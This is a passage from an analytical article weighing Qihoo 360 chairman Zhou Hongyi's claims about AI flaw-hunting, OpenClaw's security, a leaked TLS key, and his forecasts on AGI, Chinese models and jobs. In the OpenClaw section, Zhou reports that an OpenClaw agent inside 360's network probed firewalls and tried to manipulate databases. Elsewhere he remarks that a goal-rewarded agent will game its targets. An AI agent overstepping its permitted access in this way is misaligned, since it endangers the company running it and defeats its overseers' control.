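360's claim to its other famous find, a Windows flaw that had gone unnoticed for almost five years, is shakier. Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding it, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. 360 may also have found it independently. Yet in June Zhou was still telling audiences that Microsoft had recognised a five-year-old Windows flaw, apparently this one, along with the Office flaw and a ten-year-old one in Excel.

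An acknowledgement from Microsoft also doesn't prove that an AI did the work. 360 employs excellent human hackers, and its own list includes seven Microsoft acknowledgements from 2022, long before Tulongfeng. This year 360 won the Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest, and said its agents had helped find about half of the flaws it found there. That sounds believable, and it implies that people still did much of the work.

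Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, provides the most useful outside assessment. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he reviewed 360's claims for the research group Natto Thoughts in April, when the total was close to 1,000. According to SecurityWeek, he concluded that 360's abilities looked significant but did not appear to match the reasoning described for Mythos. He thought a closer comparison was Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work. He was judging an earlier version, and this field can change a lot in two months, so his assessment doesn't settle whether Zhou's June claim was true.

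360 did well in later tests. Its Tulongfeng system was the first to pass an evaluation of flaw-hunting agents by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. It also topped CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real flaws, with 99.4 per cent, the Yangtse Evening Post reported. Microsoft's system had earlier led with 88.45 per cent. This is a very strong result, but the score measures how often a system can reproduce known flaws, not how well it finds new ones.

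The same newspaper article mainly covered a less impressive honour, the World Internet Conference's selection of Tulongfeng as one of its model cases and the only one for AI flaw-hunting. Zhou chairs the conference's AI committee. There's no sign that he influenced the choice, but his position makes the award weak independent evidence.

Nobody outside 360 seems to have published a count of the 10,000 flaws, a false alarm rate or a direct comparison with Mythos. Reuters could not verify the June figures. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos*, noted that it was unclear whether anyone overseas could get access to the tool. Anthropic's claims have drawn complaints too, because only a few dozen publicly catalogued flaws are credited to it. But Mozilla has said that Mythos helped it find more than 270 flaws in Firefox, and similar confirmation from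 a customer would strengthen 360's case.

There is even less evidence for Yitianzhen, the defence system. The September publicity promised new combat data for both products but gave figures only for Tulongfeng. Journalists disagreed on whether Yitianzhen had been released. Most reported a June launch, but Wang wrote in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* that 360 still planned to release it.

By Zhou's own account, finding software flaws would not stop every attack. He said in June that many break-ins don't require one, because people choose weak passwords and fall for tricks.

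### Who learns of the flaws first

Finding a flaw can help a defender who repairs it or an attacker who keeps it secret. Zhou acknowledged both uses in his June speech, where he described AI that finds flaws as a strategic asset that could protect critical infrastructure and give an offensive advantage.

Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government before they disclose them publicly. 360 contributes to a national database that China's Ministry of State Security runs. In earlier research, Dakota Cary of Georgetown University found that the company reported at least 35 flaws a year to the database. He worries that the ministry can delay publishing flaws and use some for spying. 360 could use its own AI to supply more flaws, faster. The company did not comment to Forbes, whose report Antipov summarises.

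This doesn't show that anyone has used a flaw found by Tulongfeng in an attack. American agencies have also collected flaws, and Zhou expects them to use Mythos for offence. But the database helped confirm 360's early finds, so some of the best evidence that Tulongfeng works comes from a ministry with its own use for the results. A foreign software company has good reason to ask when it will hear about a flaw in its product.

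### OpenClaw: the warning and the sale

OpenClaw, which Chinese users call the lobster, is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. It can download software, use whatever permissions it gets and write tools it lacks.

In March 2026, 360 reported that OpenClaw's gateway, which handles connections, accepted some of them without checking who was connecting. An attacker could use this to crash the system. 360 submitted the flaw to a Chinese national database, and OpenClaw's founder confirmed it in a letter, according to DoNews' headline of 22 March, so the warning had some basis.

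Zhou went much further in October, when he told TMTPost that keeping OpenClaw inside a company was the most dangerous thing one could do and "worse than catching a virus". He said a virus isn't intelligent and antivirus software can kill it. Asked about an experiment at 360 that had reportedly almost brought the company down, Zhou said that once OpenClaw got into the internal network, it had probed firewalls and tried to manipulate databases. He compared it to the Monkey King in the heavenly peach garden, who does fine work when he is happy and smashes the trees when he is not.

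He was explaining why 360 had not built Nano Work (纳米Work), its own agent for office tasks, on OpenClaw's design. Later in the conversation he recommended that companies train their staff first, then start with personal tools such as Nano Work, without rushing to connect them to core systems. He advised waiting three to six months before working on agents for whole business processes.

Cost, as well as safety, was a reason for dropping the lobster. Zhou had complained about the bill in June. Asking the lobster about the weather could use more than ten million tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use, and a slide presentation could take over a hundred million. Wang reported cost and safety together. A company that finds a rival's design too expensive to run has an ordinary commercial reason to choose another.

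Zhou is right that an agent that chooses its own tools and has wide permissions doesn't belong on a company's internal network, and he recommended strict limits for his own product too. Comparing OpenClaw to a virus goes too far, because people write viruses to do harm, while the owner of an OpenClaw installation can isolate it and restrict its permissions. OpenClaw isn't unusual in having flaws either. 360 says Tulongfeng also found some in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which 360 had used as a model for its own design.

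### The lobster that leaked its key

360's own lobster, the Safe Lobster, had an embarrassing start when somebody leaked the private key for the web addresses it used to reach 360's servers in mid-March. A server uses its private key to prove its identity, so anyone who had this one and could redirect a user's traffic could pose as 360, read what the user typed or send a malicious update. The leak was worse because the matching certificate covered every address under that domain name.

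DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the key was genuine by checking that it matched the certificate. Posts online claimed that 360 had shipped the key inside the installer, where any customer could find it, but the match does not show where the key came from. The certificate dated from 12 March, and a new one with a different key replaced it on 16 March. DomainTools took this as a sign that 360 had noticed the leak and reacted quickly. It did not report that anyone had used the key.

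Careless handling of a secret was enough to cause the leak, without any rogue AI, and that is a basic mistake for a security company. The leak also bears on Zhou's guard agents, because a guard that can halt every other agent in a company is an attractive target, and an attacker who can impersonate the guard's server may not need to trick the guard itself.

### Published research and the September report

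Outsiders can examine some of 360's research, though Tulongfeng itself remains closed, as Zhou wants. Qihoo 360's Hugging Face page lists 58 models and 15 datasets. Many have little to do with security, such as models that generate images, match pictures to descriptions, or put make-up on faces. But *TriPlay-RL*, one of the papers, aims to make language models safer through reinforcement learning in which three roles train against one another. This resembles governing models with models, though it concerns how developers train a model, not how a guard monitors one in use.

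On 17 September 2026, 360's AI security lab published a report, summarised by Cover News (封面新闻), on how to test large models. It recommends checking where a model's data came from, whether someone can prompt it to exceed its permissions, and whether the operator can block and trace an incident. It also recommends different tests for banks, hospitals and government offices, because a mistake has different consequences in each, and continued testing after launch, because the model, its instructions and its tools keep changing.

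This is good practical advice, and a company could follow it without buying anything from 360. The lab's experts also conceded that a model's own abilities can't remove the risk entirely, a more modest claim than the slogan. Cover News described methods but gave no test results, so its article supports 360's claim to expertise better than its claim that the products work. The article then turned to one of those products, the Large Model Guard (大模型卫士), which it compared to an examiner before a model's launch and a doorman afterwards.

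## His forecasts about Chinese models and about jobs

Most of Zhou's many forecasts can't be proved wrong because they have no date or nothing to measure. Two are specific enough to check. In February 2024 he said human-level AI might be only a year or two away, but it did not arrive in that time. A month later he said the boom in programming would last at least another ten years, which could still turn out to be wrong.

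### Human-level AI in a year or two

On 16 February 2024 OpenAI unveiled Sora, a model that turned a written description into a video of up to a minute. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Zhou wrote on Weibo the same day that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, might now take one or two years instead of ten. A Sina blog post, *文生视频大模型* (2024), quotes him as saying one year, without "might". His deadline was therefore February 2025 or, if he allowed two years, February 2026.

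He thought making videos was only a small test of Sora's abilities. He was impressed that the model seemed to understand the real world. That was a lot to conclude from demonstration clips, which were all the public had at the time.

Neither account of the post includes a definition of AGI, and how far off he was depends on which one he meant. In his October 2026 interview with TMTPost, he complained that American labs had announced the age of AGI by making the term easier to satisfy. He said they now meant an AI agent that could outdo an ordinary person, rather than an AI as brilliant as Einstein. His deadline passed without AGI by the Einstein standard, and he missed by some months by the looser one, since he described the labs' announcements as recent news. A miss of some months isn't terrible, and the ten-year estimate he abandoned may turn out to be further off.

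### Catching up with America

A week after the Sora post, Zhou said that Chinese companies could narrow the gap with the United States within one or two years, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024). Any reduction in the gap, however small, would fulfil that forecast. He conceded that China would struggle for now to build a general model better than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, but thought it could beat GPT-4 in some specialised fields.

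In November 2024 Zhou told 任 and 杨 that China was already among the leaders but short of chips and data, and should work around those weaknesses. He recommended that it build models for particular industries rather than pursue ever larger ones. This advice suited 360, which doesn't compete to build the largest models.

On 12 January 2025, Zhou told fellow alumni of Xi'an Jiaotong University that the gap was closing because foreign efforts to build super-AI had run into obstacles, Huanqiu reported in *周鸿祎西安交大校友会演讲* (2025). He also said that question-and-answer systems were near their limit and that the new direction was slow, step-by-step reasoning.

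Eight days later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Zhou had been right about reasoning but less right about the kind of model, because R1 was a general model, as were the Kimi models from the Chinese lab Moonshot that alarmed Silicon Valley in 2026. He adjusted quickly, though more by voicing support for DeepSeek than by making a new forecast. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, he told Jiemian News that DeepSeek would be a key member of a Chinese "Avengers Team" of models that would counter American dominance.

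Zhou's 2024 forecast that the gap would narrow seems to have come true. R1 came out within a year and drew comparisons with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described Silicon Valley's fear that building the smartest models might no longer be enough to win. By that account, American companies still had the smartest models, and in October Zhou claimed only that Chinese models had at least reached the threshold of the world's top tier.

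His explanation that the American industry had stalled seems to have held up less well. In the same October interview, he said that the big American companies had released one new model after another to show that they were still ahead of China.

### "Absolutely certain to win"

In October Zhou told TMTPost that open source was "absolutely certain to win" (绝对必胜). Without giving dates, he set out five stages for what he calls sovereign models, meaning models that their users control. They would first serve countries in China's Belt and Road programme, then American institutions that run them privately. Next, companies would train them further on their own data, then families would have them in the living room, and finally the models would go into robots and self-driving cars.

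He also said that Chinese models already lead American ones in use and market share because of their openness. Decent evidence supports part of this. In *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势*, a report for the brokerage Guosen Securities, 张 and 陈 (2026) cited figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. By 7 April, Chinese models had handled more traffic there than American ones for five weeks running. Axios described companies moving from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones even before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

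But developers use OpenRouter to compare models and prices, so its traffic probably skews towards cheap models. It also leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from a lab. 张 and 陈 also pointed out that Chinese firms will sell at close to cost to gain market share, and that large models have weak network effects, so a model doesn't become much more useful to one customer because others use it. Customers who came for the price can easily leave for a better one. The lead in traffic is real, but it may earn little and may not last.

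Not all Chinese companies act as though open models are certain to win. Alibaba has published many open models but has not released the weights of flagships such as Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max.

Zhou did not say what would count as losing, so his forecast could hold for use but not profit, or for most everyday work but not the most capable models. His position is also politically comfortable, since President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

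### Half of all tokens

Zhou also predicted that over half of all tokens will eventually be consumed inside companies and homes, and asked how America could fail to be anxious about that. He gave a share that could be checked, but no date for reaching it.

A bigger problem is that the forecast is unclear about what counts as use inside a company. If it includes an employee using Claude at her desk, the forecast may already be true, and it gives American labs no reason to worry. Zhou presumably means models running on a company's or family's own machines. People run models that way to keep their work private, so outsiders wouldn't see most of those tokens, and the forecast would become harder to confirm as more use moved to those machines.

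He explained on 23 October why companies would want this, after DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its software for running models efficiently. In remarks carried by 澎湃新闻's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026), he said many companies rent their AI and compared them to a building that relies on somebody else's water tap. The supplier can raise the price or change the service, and their business may stop. He also asked who owns the knowledge that agents build up as they work. His worry about supply is fair, since Anthropic had switched off two models its customers used in June.

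Zhou then turned to 360's own product, a "sovereign AI operating system" that he said covered computing power, models, company knowledge, agents and security, and was already in use at some companies and government bodies. A customer who buys all of that from 360 depends on 360 instead of on other suppliers, though it can at least choose its own model. 澎湃新闻 reported that Zhou had made the remarks to its reporter. 财经网 published almost the same text that day as *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026), with no mention of a reporter and with a notice that it was company publicity, so the text probably came from a 360 press release.

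Both versions cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that sovereignty requirements could affect 30 to 40 per cent of the world's AI spending by 2030, or 500 to 600 billion dollars. The estimate doesn't establish Zhou's figure of half, because it measures spending rather than tokens, and because a company can meet many such requirements by renting a closed model from a data centre in its own country.

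### The shortage of chips

Zhou is most convincing when he concedes something. He told TMTPost that China was closing the gap in algorithms but was still held back by its total computing power, which was clearly behind that of the leaders abroad. He suggested training models on American chips, which he called "advanced weapons", as a stopgap, and using Chinese chips for inference, which means running the finished model.

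He had made the same distinction between training and inference in a speech in January 2026. According to Huanqiu, he said that training would still need the best general-purpose graphics chips, while inference would move to specialised chips that do the most work for the money. 张 and 陈 also treat limited computing power as a handicap that Chinese labs try to make up for with better engineering and data.

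The split looks sensible, but training on American chips works only as long as the US government lets China have them. If that government can prevent the next version of a model, the model isn't fully sovereign.

Chinese labs have come so close with less computing power because of engineering breakthroughs and distillation, according to Zhou. In distillation, developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. 张 and 陈 emphasised designs that need less computation for each answer. Which explanation is right matters for Zhou's forecast, because efficient engineering could put a Chinese lab in front, while distillation requires a stronger model to copy from. If distillation accounts for most of the catching up, Chinese models may stay close behind without ever taking the lead.

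Zhou also made two numerical forecasts in his January 2026 speech at the Chongli Forum. One was that the world would enter an era of ten billion agents that year, more than one for every person alive. The year is nearly over, and there is no way to tell whether he was right. Zhou often says that one AI hacker can become a thousand copies, but he didn't explain whether those copies would count as one agent or a thousand.

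The other forecast was that the use of computing power might grow a billionfold in ten years. That means growing about eightfold every year, or doubling about every four months. Electricity supply can't grow nearly that fast, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from more efficient chips and software. The forecast is specific enough to check by 2036, but because he said "might", a miss wouldn't strictly prove him wrong.

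### The argument with Robin Li

On 9 March 2024 Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, said on state television that programmers would no longer exist because everyone would be able to do their work with AI. In *Industry Voices Differ on AI's Impact on Programming Jobs*, Liu, Liu and Zheng (2024) spoke to people in the industry who disagreed. One, at a large internet company, expected AI to take over writing and testing features, but not working out what the client needs or designing the whole system.

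Zhou disagreed as well. In *AI取代程序员还不太现实*, a newspaper commentary of 15 March, 陈 (2024) reported that Zhou was certain the programming boom would not weaken within ten years. Zhou argued that even if everybody becomes a programmer of sorts, different people will make completely different things with a computer, so the AI age needs experts more. Five days later, DoNews asked readers in a headline whether they backed Li or Zhou.

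Both men expected ordinary people to be able to program, so they agreed on more than the headline implied. They disagreed about how this would affect programmers' jobs. Easier programming would mean fewer programmers if demand for software stayed roughly fixed, but there could be work for more of them if cheaper software greatly increased demand and the difficult parts still needed experts.

Zhou took a bigger risk of being proved wrong than Li. Li gave no date, so he can always say that programmers will disappear later. Zhou's forecast fails if demand clearly drops at any time before March 2034, and it can't be confirmed until then. But his word "boom" (热) is ambiguous, since it might refer to hiring, pay or the number of students who choose the subject.

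陈 supported Zhou's forecast by noting that tools such as GitHub's Copilot only assisted programmers, and asked readers to imagine an AI that could write a whole program from a few instructions, then test and run it. Programming agents now do this, so that argument no longer holds. Zhou's forecast now depends on demand for software growing faster than AI reduces the labour needed to make it.

### Somebody has to clean up

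Since then Zhou has talked less about whole professions and more about which employees will keep their jobs. At 360's twentieth anniversary in August 2025, he said that people who embrace agents will eliminate those who don't, according to Deep News' *We Need to Learn to "Slack Off" in the AI Era* (2025). In the same speech he announced that 360 would go "All In" on agents, so his advice to workers matched the company's new strategy.

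He gave a fuller answer to reporters on 24 June 2026, the day he launched Tulongfeng. 杨 (2026) reported in *周鸿祎：AI不能完全取代人，AI出错后还是需要人去收拾烂摊子* that he rejected the idea that companies could now lay off staff on a large scale. He said agents cannot simply go to work by themselves, because people have to train them, judge their results and clean up after their mistakes. He predicted that the employees who lose out will be those who don't know how to use AI.

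The claim that AI "cannot fully replace" people follows from his view that AI always goes wrong sooner or later. It's true, but it would still be true if most people lost their jobs. If agents take over the work of a team of twenty and two people stay to correct them, AI has not fully replaced the team, but eighteen people are out of a job. Learning to use AI may help someone become one of the two who stay, but it can't save all twenty jobs.

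Zhou's own plans also leave less work for people. In October he defined an "AI native" business for TMTPost as one where AI completes a whole cycle of work without depending on people. He sells network defence on the promise that it runs itself, and he wants guard agents to catch other agents' mistakes, which is some of the cleaning up he had reserved for humans in June.

### The August staff letter

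Zhou applied these ideas to his own managers in a letter to all staff on 17 August 2026, reported by Phoenix's technology site in *周鸿祎发布全员信* (2026). He told every manager to deliver at least one AI product or business innovation, one core process rebuilt around AI, and one substantial piece of work done personally with AI, all of which count in the annual review. He also said managers should stop being "approval machines" and become coaches to "super-individuals", his term for employees who can do far more with AI's help. He described the changes as 360 starting its business again with AI.

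Making managers do some of the work is a good idea, because people who have used an agent for a real job tend to know where it fails. The targets are cruder, because a manager who needs one AI innovation by the end of the year has an incentive to find the easiest way to produce one. Zhou has warned that an agent rewarded for reaching a goal will do much the same.

The letter also came with organisational changes. 360 would flatten its hierarchy, steer junior managers back towards innovating as individuals, and recruit more new graduates to make the workforce younger. DoNews reported the same measures. The graduate hiring is the most interesting of them, since many people expect AI to take beginners' jobs first. Outsiders could check it if 360 published how many graduates it hired before and after the changes.

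A company that hires more graduates can still shrink if it lets go of a larger number of older, better-paid employees, and its workforce would be "younger" whether it grew or shrank. Neither report of the letter gives a headcount or mentions dismissals. According to *周鸿祎忙而不茫*, 360 was already saving money on wages in 2023, well before it staked its future on agents, so even a smaller payroll now would not by itself show that AI had replaced anyone.
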